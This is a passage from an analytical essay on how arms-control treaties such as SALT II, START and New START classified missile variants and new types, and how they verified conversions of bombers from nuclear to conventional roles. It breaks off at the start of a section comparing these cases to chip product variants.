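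A new type of missile could differ from one earlier type in its propellant and from another in its diameter. The throw-weight test was stricter, because the owner had to measure both the heavier payload and the changed first stage against the same earlier type. The parties also kept the dimensions of retired missiles as a baseline, so a state could not scrap a type and later bring it back as a new one. A state also could not create a new type by moving a missile from a silo to a submarine. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, such a missile would count as both land-based and submarine-launched, and the rules for its old type would still apply.

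The United States benefited from the rule on stages. Its STARS research booster used the first two stages of the old Polaris A-3 submarine missile, with a third motor on top. The parties agreed that STARS was not a Polaris because it had a different number of stages. This put the booster outside START altogether, according to the US commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*.

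### Why the margins grew

The SALT II negotiators settled on a 5 percent margin after realizing that their instruments would have trouble detecting smaller changes. START's margins were wider, but the limits of measurement do not explain why. By 1991 the two sides had agreed to exhibit missiles to each other and to stop encrypting telemetry on most test flights, so they could have enforced tighter margins than in 1979.

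A more likely explanation is that the owner's incentive had reversed. A narrow margin restrains the owner when a treaty bans new types, because even a modest redesign crosses it, but it helps the owner when a new type brings a new warhead number. With a 5 percent threshold, a state could have lengthened an old missile by slightly more than 5 percent, declared it new and obtained a higher number. This explanation fits the American commentary on the definition, which says the intent was to make the declaring side "undertake significant effort, including engineering development and flight-testing".

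The incentive came mainly from one sentence in Article V, which, in the State Department's text of the treaty, forbids a party to increase the number of warheads attributed to an existing or new type. If a missile entered the treaty with one warhead, its owner could never deploy it with three. To lawfully deploy more warheads per missile, the owner needed a missile that qualified as a new type.

START also limited how far an owner could understate a new type's warheads. The number attributed to it was the largest number of reentry vehicles it had carried in a flight test, but for most designs there was a minimum based on throw-weight:

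minimum = the whole number just below (0.4 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested)

Under START, a new missile with a throw-weight of 1,200 kilograms that had flown with three reentry vehicles of 100 kilograms each would count as carrying four warheads. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 480 kilograms, and 480 ÷ 100 is 4.8, which rounds down to four. SALT II had dealt with spare capacity by requiring a single reentry vehicle to make up half the throw-weight on certain missiles. START's formula was more lenient toward single-warhead missiles, because it counted a new missile tested with one reentry vehicle as one warhead as long as that vehicle made up at least a fifth of the throw-weight.

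START also let each side reduce the warhead count of a few existing missile types. Without a further limit, a state could have received credit for the reduction and then moved the warheads to a new missile. The treaty therefore barred any new type of ICBM from carrying more warheads than the smallest reduced number on any of the owner's existing ICBMs. Reductions to the American Minuteman III did not trigger this restriction.

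The throw-weight rules worked similarly. If a state raised an existing type's throw-weight by 30 percent, past the 21 percent cap, and also changed the first stage by 5 percent, the missile could qualify as a new type. If the first stage stayed the same and nothing else crossed a threshold, the missile was still the old type, and its extra throw-weight violated the treaty. A state therefore could not avoid the limit by putting a much better motor in a missile of the old shape.

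Under START, the owner of a heavy ICBM such as the Soviet SS-18 still had the SALT II incentive to describe a modified missile as an old one. The treaty classed an ICBM as heavy if its launch-weight exceeded 106,000 kilograms or its throw-weight exceeded 4,350 kilograms. It banned new types of heavy ICBM and forbade any increase in either weight for existing ones. START used the same definition of a new type for this ban and for its counting rule, so the definition had a different effect in each.

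The negotiators foresaw at least one way to pass off a variant as a new type. A missile can carry a heavier payload over a shorter distance, so its owner could make throw-weight appear to grow by testing at short range. If a party claimed an ICBM was new because of its throw-weight, START generally required a test at a range of 11,000 kilometers, or 10,000 if the missile could not carry the payload that far. The parties removed the shorter option for any missile declared new in relation to the SS-25. The SS-25 had already flown its heaviest payload more than 10,000 kilometers, and the American commentary warned that the Soviets could otherwise show a large increase "without significant redesign of the missile". The United States had accused the Soviets in 1985 of passing off the SS-25 as an old missile, and by 1991 it was guarding against the opposite claim about the SS-25's successors.

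### The SS-25 and SS-13 under START's rules

START listed both the SS-13 and the SS-25 as existing types, so neither had to pass the test for a new type, and the treaty did not reopen the dispute over whether the SS-25 was a modernized SS-13. The SS-25 measurements that the website Russian strategic nuclear forces took from START's data exchange still show, at least in part, how the test would have treated the two missiles.

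Both missiles had three solid-fuel stages, so the SS-25 could be new only through its size or weight. This table gives the SS-13 measurements that would have made it so:

| Feature | SS-25 | SS-13 figure needed for the SS-25 to be new |
|---|---|---|
| Launch-weight | 45.1 metric tons | 41.0 or less, or 50.2 or more |
| Length without front section | 18.5 m | 16.81 or less, or 20.56 or more |
| First-stage length | 7.4 m | 6.72 or less, or 8.23 or more |
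| First-stage diameter | 1.80 m | 1.71 or less, or 1.90 or more |
| Throw-weight and first-stage length together | 1,000 kg and 7.4 m | 826 kg or less, and a first stage of 7.04 m or less, or 7.79 m or more |

According to the website, a 21 percent increase over the SS-25's throw-weight would be 1,210 kilograms, so the SS-25's throw-weight was 1,000 kilograms. The American estimate of a 50 percent difference then puts the SS-13's throw-weight at about 667 kilograms.

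The American estimate of the SS-25's throw-weight would easily have met START's 21 percent threshold. But throw-weight was the main basis of the US charge in 1985, and under START throw-weight alone never makes a missile new. Unless the first stage or some other measurement had also changed enough, the SS-25 would have counted as an SS-13, and the US complaint would have been about an illegal increase in throw-weight instead of a new type.

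Much less would have depended on whether the SS-25 was a new type or a variant of the SS-13. Each missile carried a single reentry vehicle, so the Soviet Union could not have gained warheads by reclassifying the SS-25. The classification would have affected the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles, which START capped at 3,600 metric tons. Even after 1991, the Americans had limited opportunities to measure the SS-13. The U.S. State Department's *Annex 11 to the Inspection Protocol* provided that the Soviets would not exhibit it as an assembled missile.

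### Topol-M, a variant by ten kilograms

In the 1990s Russia developed a successor to the SS-25, which it calls the Topol. The successor is the Topol-M, or SS-27 in the United States. Russia declared it a variant of the SS-25, and the parties used that classification in their own documents. For example, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's agreement on how Russia would show the missile to inspectors is titled *Exhibition of the RS-12M ICBM, Variant 2, for Silo Launcher*, where RS-12M is the treaty designation of the SS-25.

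The declared data support the classification, though only just:

| Feature | SS-25 | Topol-M | Change | START threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch-weight | 45.1 t | 47.2 t | +4.7% | 10% |
| Length without front section | 18.5 m | 17.9 m | −3.2% | 10% |
| First-stage length | 7.4 m | 6.9 m | −6.8% | 10%, or 5% with the throw-weight increase |
| First-stage diameter | 1.80 m | 1.86 m | +3.3% | 5% |
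| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 1,200 kg | +20% | 21%, with the first-stage change |

Three of the Topol-M's dimensions had changed by more than 3 percent, so Russia had to declare it as at least a variant. Its first stage had changed enough to meet half of the throw-weight test for a new type. The other half required a throw-weight of 1,210 kilograms, and the Topol-M had about 1,200. Under SALT II's 5 percent rule, the 20 percent increase in throw-weight would have made it a new type, though the two treaties measured throw-weight somewhat differently.

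The result also depended on how the parties measured the first stage. For this test, START uses the length of the solid rocket motor, which fell from 7.4 to 6.9 meters. The data exchange also gives a longer measurement for the stage, which fell by less than 1 percent, from 8.10 to 8.04 meters. If START had used that measurement, no increase in throw-weight could have qualified a missile with the Topol-M's first stage as a new type.

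The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces argued that the negotiators had designed the definition so that the Topol-M could pass as a variant, though the website did not consider it one. The ten-kilogram gap makes this plausible. But Russian engineers may instead have designed the missile to fit an existing definition, which would have produced the same numbers. Rounding to the nearest 50 kilograms may also have contributed, since 1,200 was the highest multiple of 50 that the 21 percent cap allowed.

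Classifying the Topol-M as a variant of the SS-25 spared Russia START's requirements for a new type. The treaty required two preannounced test flights, a minimum throw-weight based on what the missile could carry 11,000 kilometers, and mobile launchers that the other side could tell from existing ones. In return, Russia had to accept the SS-25's limit of one warhead, which was a minor constraint while the Topol-M carried only one.

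### Yars and the second claim

On May 29, 2007, Russia tested a missile it called the RS-24, later named Yars. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* soon reported that it was a Topol-M with multiple warheads. The missile had a new warhead section, its guidance shared technology with that of the Bulava submarine missile, and it would carry no more than six warheads. Kristensen, in *Russian ICBM Force Modernization*, also described it as essentially a Topol-M with a modified bus, and thought it could carry up to four warheads.

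Russia had a practical reason to want the change. It was deploying the Topol-M slowly, and by 2013 it had only 78, each with one warhead. With four warheads each, 78 missiles would have carried 312. But Russia had declared the Topol-M a variant of the SS-25, and START did not allow the number of warheads on an existing type to increase. Russia therefore called the RS-24 a new missile. US intelligence called it the SS-27 Mod 2, which implies a modified Topol-M. CSIS's *RT-2PM2 Topol-M (SS-27 Mod 1 “Sickle B”)* notes that Russia treats the RS-24 as a distinct system, while others sometimes class it as an SS-27.

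Whether the RS-24 could legally be new depended on which missile was the baseline. If it had the Topol-M's dimensions, as it apparently did, the only realistic way to qualify was through throw-weight and first-stage length. START's wording leaves room for three answers:

| Baseline | Change in first-stage length | Throw-weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original SS-25, with its original throw-weight | 6.8% | 1,210 kg |
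| Original SS-25, with the type's updated throw-weight | 6.8% | 1,452 kg |
| Topol-M | None | No figure would be enough |

The website favored the original SS-25 figures. By those figures, the RS-24 needed less than 1 percent more throw-weight than the Topol-M, an increase the website considered feasible. Because of rounding, Russia would probably have had to declare a throw-weight of 1,250 kilograms for the RS-24, about 4 percent more than the Topol-M's.

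The treaty's text seems to fit the 1,452-kilogram reading better. START compares a new missile with earlier types, and the Topol-M was a variant, so there is a good case for using the original SS-25's dimensions. For throw-weight, however, the parties agreed to use the type's "accountable" figure, the greatest shown in flight, which the Topol-M had raised to 1,200 kilograms for every SS-25. The separate cap on growth refers to the "initial" throw-weight, a word the new-type rule does not use. If the difference was deliberate, Russia could not count the Topol-M's gain toward qualifying the RS-24 as new. A missile that was essentially a Topol-M would have had great difficulty reaching 1,452 kilograms.

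Russia did not have to settle the matter, because it could declare the RS-24 a prototype and wait for START to expire in December 2009. START defined a prototype as a missile of a new type that has no attributed warheads or throw-weight yet, has flown no more than 20 times and has no deployed launchers. According to the website, Russia had to report the missile's size and weight right away but could withhold the final throw-weight.

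The United States went along with this, agreeing in a commission statement published by the U.S. Department of Defense to treat a converted SS-27 test launcher as a launcher for the "RS-24 ICBM prototype". Since a prototype is by definition a new type, the wording gave some support to the Russian classification. But the statement dealt with the conversion of one launcher, so it is weak evidence of an American finding that the missile was new. According to the website, Washington had probably accepted the prototype explanation, and the administration did not intend to extend the treaty anyway.

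Russia deployed the first RS-24s in 2010, after START had expired. Because New START counted actual warheads, Russia no longer needed a new type to get a higher warhead count. Russia had made opposite claims about essentially the same missile, first that it was close enough to the SS-25 to be a variant and later that it was different enough to be a new type. Each claim matched the number of warheads Russia wanted to deploy at the time.

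A later dispute, over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile, resembled the one over the SS-25. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The United States said that Russia had flown the 9M729 farther than 500 kilometers. Russia replied that the missile was an improved version of the permitted 9M728 and could fly no more than 480 kilometers. As under SALT II, the owner had reason to present its missile as a modest change to a lawful one. But the INF Treaty banned missiles by range, so even a genuine variant would have been illegal if it had flown too far. Flight data could have settled the question, but the United States did not publish any. The first Trump administration withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a sharp critic of Russia's record, blames the treaty's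 end on Russia's violation.

### Who declares and who decides

Under START, each side made the initial classification of its own weapons by declaring their types and variants in the treaty's data exchange. According to FAS, each side also had to report any change in the data within five days, including the type and variant of the weapons concerned. The United States chose not to declare variants among its B-52 test bombers, partly to avoid having to exhibit them to show that they were distinguishable.

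If an owner claimed that a missile was new because of its launch-weight, the other side could have it weighed or have its weight determined by another agreed method. The U.S. Department of Defense's list of commission agreements includes one on how to do this. The owner also announced two flights of each new type in advance, which gave the other side time to prepare its monitoring equipment. Those flights had to take place either within the year before the missile came under the treaty's main limits or among its last five tests before then, so the measurements would come from something close to the finished missile.

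Disagreements went to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, START's equivalent of SALT II's Standing Consultative Commission. The U.S. State Department's *JCIC Agreements* lists its five members after the breakup of the Soviet Union as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The commission worked through agreements among these governments and had no independent judge, so it could settle a question only if the governments in dispute wanted it settled.

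Much of the commission's work was practical. When a party deployed a new type of missile or retired an old one, START provided for changes to the missile sizes that inspectors used as a reference, as the U.S. State Department's *Annex 12 to the Inspection Protocol* sets out. The commission also changed the sizes for the Topol-M, although that missile was only a variant, because inspectors would otherwise have looked for a missile with the SS-25's dimensions.

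Inspectors also had to confirm that the SS-25 carried only one warhead, but Russia covered the missile's front section during inspections, so they could not see how many reentry vehicles were underneath. The U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) describes the solution. Russia demonstrated the cover at a missile base in February 2006, and the two sides recorded its length and three diameters. At later inspections, American inspectors would measure each dimension twice, check that each average was within 5 percent of the recorded figure, and seal the cover's parts so that nobody could take them apart unnoticed. The statement calls this indirect confirmation that the missile carried no more than the one warhead attributed to its type.

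Under the protocol published by the State Department, when the parties disputed a missile's throw-weight, the owner's declared figure stood until the commission resolved the matter. According to the US analysis available from the Federation of American Scientists, an objection could neither keep the figure out of the official data nor stop the owner from deploying a new missile. The other side could still accuse the owner of a violation. The rule kept the counting system working while the parties disagreed, but it gave an owner with a doubtful figure little reason to settle the dispute quickly. It covered only the throw-weight figure, not how to count a missile while the parties disagreed about whether it was new.

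The parties to START left a few questions for the commission to decide. Because a new type's first seven flights normally did not count toward its throw-weight, a missile deployed before its eighth flight would have had no clear throw-weight rating. The parties agreed to work out a procedure if this happened. They also left open whether the 40 percent rule should apply to a missile with a "fundamentally new" front section. Until they agreed, such a missile would be counted as carrying only the largest number of reentry vehicles it had flown with. Since this could favor the owner, each side could have no more than two such types.

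For large bombers, the burden of proof fell on the owner. A bomber counted as heavy if it could fly more than 8,000 kilometers without refueling, under set conditions, or if it carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles. Range is hard to judge from outside, so the negotiators added a size test. If any bomber of a type covered more than 310 square meters when seen from above, every bomber of that type counted as heavy, unless the owner gave the commission information that satisfied the other side that the type met neither of the first two criteria. The negotiators chose 310 square meters to include new bombers about as large as the Soviet Backfire.

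Under START's throw-weight rule, a state could keep its own disputed figure in place by withholding agreement. The bomber rule instead gave the owner a reason to produce evidence, because it had to count a disputed large bomber until the other side was satisfied. That rule would have suited the SS-25 dispute better, because the Soviet Union knew both missiles' throw-weights and faced no immediate penalty under SALT II for keeping them secret. But it also let the other side withhold its agreement without good reason. The 310-square-meter threshold limited this risk by confining the presumption to large aircraft.

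On July 29, 1991, two days before START was signed, the United States formally accepted the Soviet throw-weight calculation for the SS-N-23, a submarine-launched missile, without giving up its own view. To avoid setting a precedent, it reserved the right to contest the figure for any similar design, whether a new type or a modification of an existing one.

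## Telling nuclear bombers from conventional ones

Missiles of different types usually differ in size or weight, but two bombers with different roles can have identical dimensions. The Soviet Union used the airframe of its Tupolev-95 nuclear bomber for trainers and naval reconnaissance planes, and flew some of its Myasishchev bombers as tankers. An American B-52 can carry nuclear cruise missiles or only conventional weapons. The percentage margins that separate missile variants from new types can't distinguish a nuclear B-52 from a conventional one, because removing the nuclear equipment doesn't change the plane's length.

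A treaty that counts conventional bombers at a lower rate, or not at all, raises two questions. The first is whether the other side can see which planes have lost the nuclear role, and the second is how easily the owner could restore it. SALT II and START dealt mostly with the first question, while the United States and Russia disagreed about the second under New START.

Writers often confuse two treaty terms. SALT II uses "functionally related observable differences" (FRODs) to mean visible features that show whether an airplane can perform a certain mission. START's defined term, "distinguishable", covers a wider set of differences. The Nautilus Institute (2024), in a guide to identifying nuclear-capable B-52s, for example, used the SALT II term for features of planes that the United States converted under New START.

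### SALT II's visible differences

SALT II classified heavy bombers by type, and every bomber of a heavy type counted as one. In 1979 the types were the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. Future types could join the list if they could do the same job as well or better. Any type equipped for cruise missiles or air-launched ballistic missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometers could also join.

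An individual airplane could escape the presumption if it had functionally related observable differences (FRODs). The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* required these differences to indicate that the plane could not perform the mission in question and to be verifiable by the other side's national technical means, such as satellites. A new coat of paint would meet only the second requirement, since a satellite can see it but it doesn't affect what the plane can drop. Rewiring inside the fuselage might make the plane unable to perform the mission, but a satellite could not see the change. The treaty let the parties take cooperative measures to make remote monitoring more effective, though the clause does not specify any.

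The test was also specific to a mission. A plane with features showing that it could not launch long-range cruise missiles could still count as a heavy bomber because it could drop bombs.

The clearest case was the 31 Myasishchev airplanes that the Soviet Union was using as tankers when the two leaders signed the treaty. Their use as tankers did not exempt them. Moscow had to give them FRODs within six months of the treaty's entry into force, so that observers could tell they could no longer serve as heavy bombers. The deadline never arrived because SALT II never entered into force.

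The negotiators handled the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine plane, differently. They agreed that in its existing configuration it was a different type from the listed heavy bombers, and the FROD rule did not apply to it. The Soviet Union could keep improving it as an anti-submarine system, but the parties added that the exemption set no precedent for other aircraft. They had reason to be careful, because the plane closely resembled the Tupolev-95. The US government's later commentary on START, published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the two designs as "essentially identical". A general rule strict enough to cover disguised bombers would probably have covered the Tupolev-142 too, so the negotiators exempted it by name.

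SALT II used a weaker test for bombers with cruise missiles. The treaty counted bombers with long-range cruise missiles and missiles with multiple warheads together under a lower ceiling of 1,320. If the usual presumption had applied, a single B-52 with cruise missiles would have put the entire B-52 fleet under that ceiling. The strict FROD test would not have exempted the ordinary B-52s, because they had no visible feature that prevented them from carrying cruise missiles. The parties therefore agreed that heavy bombers of existing types needed only "externally observable differences" from those with cruise missiles to stay outside the ceiling, and that these differences did not have to be related to the plane's function.

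The United States met this requirement with a small addition to the wing. Beginning in 1982, according to the aviation website AirVectors, it equipped 98 B-52Gs to carry 12 cruise missiles each on wing pylons. It fitted these aircraft with "strakelets", small extensions at the front edge of the wing where it meets the fuselage, so that the Soviets could recognize them. The strakelets showed which B-52Gs had been modified, but nothing about the wing of an unmodified B-52G prevented the United States from modifying it later.

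The label made the ceiling enforceable, at least in the sense that both sides could count the bombers under it. When the 131st B-52 with cruise missiles entered service in November 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* could report that this one plane had put the United States over the limit of 1,320. These figures imply that the country had 1,190 other weapons under the same ceiling. If all B-52s had counted, it would have passed the limit years earlier.

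### START's test of the whole airplane

START's negotiators could rely on more evidence, because inspectors could examine the aircraft up close. The treaty defines "distinguishable" by all the functional and external differences, taken together, that the other side can observe by national technical means. If the inspecting side finds those observations inconclusive, differences visible during an inspection also count.

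The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, the US government's commentary, explains how the two kinds of difference fit together:

1. There must always be a functional difference, since this is what makes one plane truly different from another.
2. The functional difference may be somewhere a satellite cannot see, such as inside a weapons bay.
3. If so, the owner must also give the plane an external difference.
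4. Inspectors must be able to see the external difference, but the owner does not have to make sure that satellites can detect it or park the plane where they might.

Under SALT II's main rule, a feature that satellites could see had to reveal a plane's function. START let the owner disable a plane with a hidden change and add an outside mark so observers could identify the altered planes. This made cheaper conversions possible, but the mark was of little use without inspections, because a state could put it on planes it had not altered.

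Each side chose the distinguishing features of its own bombers and demonstrated them at exhibitions. During the negotiations, the Soviets complained that the American features would be inadequate. On July 21, 1991, ten days before the signing, US negotiators responded by stating for the record that each side was responsible for choosing "meaningful" features. A party that found the other's features insufficient could raise the matter in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission.

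The Soviets also raised the question of reversibility. START refers to bombers "not equipped" for a particular kind of weapon, and the Soviet delegation wanted this to mean "cannot be equipped". According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the US commentary, the parties agreed to reject that reading. "Not equipped" would describe the airplane as it stood and imply nothing about whether it could hypothetically carry the weapon. The agreed statement, in the Federation's text of the annex, requires only that distinguishing features confirm that the equipment is absent.

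The American position made practical sense because almost any large airplane can carry almost any weapon if its owner spends enough on it. Short of scrapping a bomber, it would have been hard to prove that it "cannot be equipped." But the Soviets were right that a bomber could satisfy START's definition on the day of the inspection and return to nuclear service some months later.

### Who could claim conventional status

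START closed part of that gap by limiting which bombers could leave the nuclear count and how many could leave it at once. The parties had a strong incentive to remove bombers from the count because the treaty's main ceilings covered "deployed" heavy bombers, and by definition a heavy bomber equipped only for non-nuclear weapons was not deployed, even if it flew every day.

The first limit was age. A heavy bomber could become conventional only if it was "non-modern", meaning that its type had first arrived at an air base more than ten years earlier. The US commentary traces this rule to a Soviet fear that the United States would declare its most advanced bomber, the stealth B-2, conventional and so exempt it from the treaty's central limits. In September 1990 American negotiators stated that any modern conventional bomber a party deployed would count as a nuclear bomber without long-range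 cruise missiles.

The ten-year waiting period started when the first plane of a type entered service, so even a newly built plane qualified once that period had passed. The first B-2 reached its base in December 1993, so the United States could have converted B-2s to conventional bombers under START from December 2003, six years before the treaty expired, but it kept them nuclear. The rule protected the Soviet Union against a sudden exemption for a new bomber and gave it a decade to study the plane, but the protection was temporary.

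The second limit was a conversion procedure. To count as conventional, a plane had to meet the physical requirements in START's Conversion or Elimination Protocol as well as fly only conventional missions.

The third was a ceiling in Article IV, which allowed each side no more than 75 conventional heavy bombers, former heavy bombers and training heavy bombers combined. A "former heavy bomber" was a reconnaissance plane, tanker or jamming plane built on a heavy bomber's airframe, with no nuclear weapons and no conventional weapons for attacking surface targets. A plane did not have to be ten years old to qualify. When the two sides signed START, only the Soviet Union had any former heavy bombers.

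A shared ceiling limits how much a state can gain by reversing conversions, though it doesn't prevent reversal. Suppose a state had filled all 75 places with converted B-52Hs and then secretly reversed every conversion. A B-52H can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so the state would have gained room for 1,500 warheads, a quarter of START's limit of 6,000.

The ceiling also made it worth arguing over which unarmed planes belonged under it, and the Soviet aircraft again needed exceptions by name:

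| Soviet aircraft | Status under START |
|---|---|
| Three Myasishchevs converted to carry oversized cargo for the Soviet space shuttle | Outside the category of former heavy bombers |
| All other Myasishchevs | Former heavy bombers |
| 37 Tupolev-95RTs naval reconnaissance planes | Exempt |
| Any further Tupolev-95RTs | Former heavy bombers |
| All Tupolev-142s | Exempt |
| Tupolev-95U trainers | Training heavy bombers |

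Unlike the Tupolev-142 exemption, the exemption for the reconnaissance planes covered a fixed number of aircraft, so the Soviet Union could not expand it by building more. The Soviets supported their case for the 37 planes with a letter saying that these aircraft had never carried air-to-surface weapons, had external features that distinguished them from Tupolev-95 bombers, and were all at naval air bases.

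START had a general exclusion for maritime bombers too, but it did not apply to models or modifications of an existing heavy bomber. A successor to the American P-3 Orion patrol plane would therefore not count as a bomber, but new Soviet Tupolev-95s would, even if the Soviet Union called them patrol planes. START also barred both sides from putting nuclear weapons on airplanes not originally built as bombers, such as large airliners, if the planes met the treaty's range or size threshold for a heavy bomber.

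### How the United States converted the B-1B and B-52H

The B-1B was converted more thoroughly. When Washington was considering a START III, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For Bombers, Does START Equal Stop?* noted that all B-1Bs had already moved to conventional-only use. The Air Force could have reversed that change of mission with an order. The physical work began under START. Master Sergeant Brian Hudson, who managed B-1 avionics at Air Force Global Strike Command, described it in Military.com's *START Lanced the B-1's Nukes* (2017). Crews modified the exterior attachment points so that nuclear pylons would no longer fit, cut and removed the wire bundles in the weapons bays that would have armed nuclear weapons, and destroyed the pylons.

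Officials told Military.com that the B-1B would never be nuclear-capable again. That is an overstatement, since a government could physically restore the capability. But it would have to make new pylons, install them and new wiring on each plane, and presumably recertify the planes for nuclear weapons. A large program of that kind would be hard to hide.

New START defined conversion by its result. Under its protocol, as the Nautilus Institute quotes it, the owner could modify all weapons bays and all external pylon attachments to make them incapable of employing nuclear weapons, do the same to all the launcher assemblies that hold the missiles, or use other procedures. Modifying the launcher assemblies could leave the airframe largely unchanged. After converting the first plane of a kind, the owner exhibited it, and the other side could inspect it against a list of distinguishing features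 the owner had supplied beforehand.

In April 2014 the United States announced that it would convert 42 B-52Hs, 30 of them in active service and 12 in storage. It exhibited the first in September 2015 and finished by March 2017. It converted 41 because it lost one of the planned aircraft in an accident. That left 46 nuclear-capable B-52Hs in an active fleet of 76.

The B-52H's distinguishing features were on its exterior, on the underside of its wings and fuselage, and in its weapons bay. The external feature is a pair of small horizontal fins, each about 30 centimeters long, on the sides of the rear fuselage, which the analyst Hans Kristensen calls "New START fins". They are reportedly antennas left over from old jamming equipment and no longer do anything. B-52Hs converted to a conventional role no longer have the fins, which distinguishes them from the nuclear-capable ones.

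These fins are easy to see. Working mainly from public photographs that showed the fins and the serial numbers on the nose and tail, the Nautilus Institute classified all 76 active B-52Hs as nuclear or conventional, with high confidence for all but one. A government with satellites and inspectors should do at least as well. But anyone with the right tools can remove a fin. The institute points out that a missing fin proves nothing by itself and only signals to the Russians that the United States says it has made the real changes. The Russians had to trust that the changes on the exhibited plane really removed its nuclear capability, and that the Air Force had repeated them on the other 40.

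Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department official responsible for verification, emphasized that New START's bomber inspections allowed inspectors to check objects inside the bomb bay with radiation detectors, according to Inside Defense's *START Compliance*. A detector can show that an object in the bay is not a nuclear weapon, but not whether the bay could hold one later.

### Russia's objection

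On February 5, 2018, the day New START's limits took effect, Russia formally notified the United States that it could not confirm some of the American conversions. These were 41 B-52Hs and 56 Trident II launch tubes that the United States had disabled on its submarines. In a statement reproduced on the website Derechos, the Russian foreign ministry argued that Washington had reached its declared totals partly by removing these weapons from the count on its own authority. Russia cited a clause of the protocol that, it said, required converted weapons to be unfit for their old use in a way the other side could confirm.

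The ministry's smaller complaint was about the United States reclassifying four "silo training launchers" as "training silos", a category the ministry said did not exist in the treaty. In the ministry's view, the United States had removed the four launchers from the treaty count by renaming them.

The complaint bore mainly on one of the treaty's three ceilings, the limit of 800 on deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers together. The US figure for February 2018, as the Arms Control Association (2018) reported it, was exactly 800. If one puts back everything Russia objected to, the United States was about an eighth over the limit:

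| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Total declared by the United States | 800 |
| Converted Trident II launchers | 56 |
| Converted B-52Hs | 41 |
| Renamed training silos | 4 |
| Total if none of these changes counted | 901 |

The United States would still have been under the other limits. It declared 652 deployed missiles and bombers against a limit of 700, and adding all 41 B-52Hs brings that figure to 693. Empty submarine tubes do not count toward it. At one warhead per bomber, the 41 would have raised the American warhead total from 1,350 to 1,391, well below the limit of 1,550.

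In October 2018 Russia's foreign ministry repeated the figures and said of the American claim to have met the limits, "We cannot verify that", according to TASS (2018). In another statement that TASS carried, the ministry called the refits "manipulations". That December, Russian authorities sent an unsigned letter directly to American lawmakers, an unusual step that The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* (2019) recounts. Military.com's *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019) reported that Moscow warned the problem could hurt talks on extending the treaty in 2021. The two governments extended it without resolving the dispute.

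The United States held that it had met its obligations. On February 22, 2018, the State Department issued totals that excluded the converted weapons. According to the Nautilus Institute, the United States maintained that inspections could verify the way it had carried out the conversions. The institute also notes that the treaty did not require bomber conversions to be irreversible.

The American reading on irreversibility seems right. The protocol required that a converted bomber be "incapable of employing nuclear armaments", which describes the bomber's condition, and the negotiators could have added a requirement of permanence if they had agreed on it. Still, "incapable" is stronger than START's "not equipped", and it brought the text closer to what the Soviets had wanted in 1991. Neither treaty stated how much time, money or work it should take to undo a conversion, so the two governments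 could interpret the same word differently.

Russia's stated complaint, though, was that it could not confirm the result, and on this point it had the better case. Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *After New START*, suggest that the problem was electronic. Inspectors could look at the bombers' weapons bays, but the inspection rules gave them no way to assess whether certain electronics there could still arm and release a nuclear missile. To let the Russians test this equipment, the United States would have had to reveal how its nuclear bombers work. Nothing in the public record shows that the Americans left the equipment functional, but the treaty gave the two sides no agreed way to settle what counted as sufficient proof.

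### The price of changing back

American officials later supplied the best evidence that the B-52H conversions were easy to reverse. In June 2024, as Congress prepared for the end of the treaty, both houses adopted amendments to restore all the conventional B-52Hs to nuclear capability. Albon (2024), in *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*, reported the service's estimate, which comes to $150,000 each for about 30 planes. An official in the Air Force's B-52 program office said of the work, "we know how to do it and it's relatively easy."

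Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot now at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, called the partial conversion of the fleet "a hedge against future uncertainty". If that was the intention, the Russians were right to suspect that the Americans wanted to be able to change the planes back. That intention alone would not have broken the treaty, which allowed such a hedge as long as the converted planes stayed incapable of using nuclear weapons while the treaty was in force.

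The law President Joe Biden signed in December 2024 was milder than the June amendments. It authorized the Air Force to reconvert the bombers once New START had lapsed, but did not require it to. If the administration chose to go ahead, work had to start within 30 days of the treaty's expiration, by March 7, 2026, and finish by the end of 2029. This long schedule is compatible with the low estimate, because the deadline is only an outer limit and the planes would also need certification for nuclear weapons, which could take longer than refitting them.

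Scappatura and Tanter calculate that reconverting the 30 active planes would raise the number of nuclear-capable B-52Hs from 46 to 76, and the number of cruise missiles they could carry from 920 to 1,520. They conclude that this would substantially expand American capacity to deliver nuclear weapons. But by their own figures, the United States has only about 500 of these missiles for its B-52s, and the 46 planes that were never converted can already carry nearly twice that many. Until the Air Force gets more missiles, reconversion would add no warheads. It would mostly spread the existing missiles over more aircraft, reducing the average from about 11 per plane to fewer than seven. This has some military value because a dispersed force is harder to destroy on the ground.

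A limit on the missiles themselves would therefore have held back a quick American buildup better than the changes to the airplanes did. New START counted each bomber as one warhead and did not limit the missiles. Under that treaty, the United States could keep the option of returning converted B-52Hs to nuclear use for about the price of a few cruise missiles. A treaty drafter who expects conversions to be reversible, as they would be for a chip limited by its software, can either make reversal expensive, as the Air Force did when it destroyed the B-1B's pylons, or cap the number of converted items, as START did at 75.

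## How one chip design becomes several products

A cut-down chip usually keeps the same die as the full version, much as a bomber converted to conventional use keeps its airframe. Designing a large die is expensive, so chip companies try to get several products out of each one. They switch off parts of it, pair it with different memory, put two copies in one package or sell it under another name. Some of these changes are reversible, and it is rarely clear from a model name which changes the company made.

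### Sorting dies by what works

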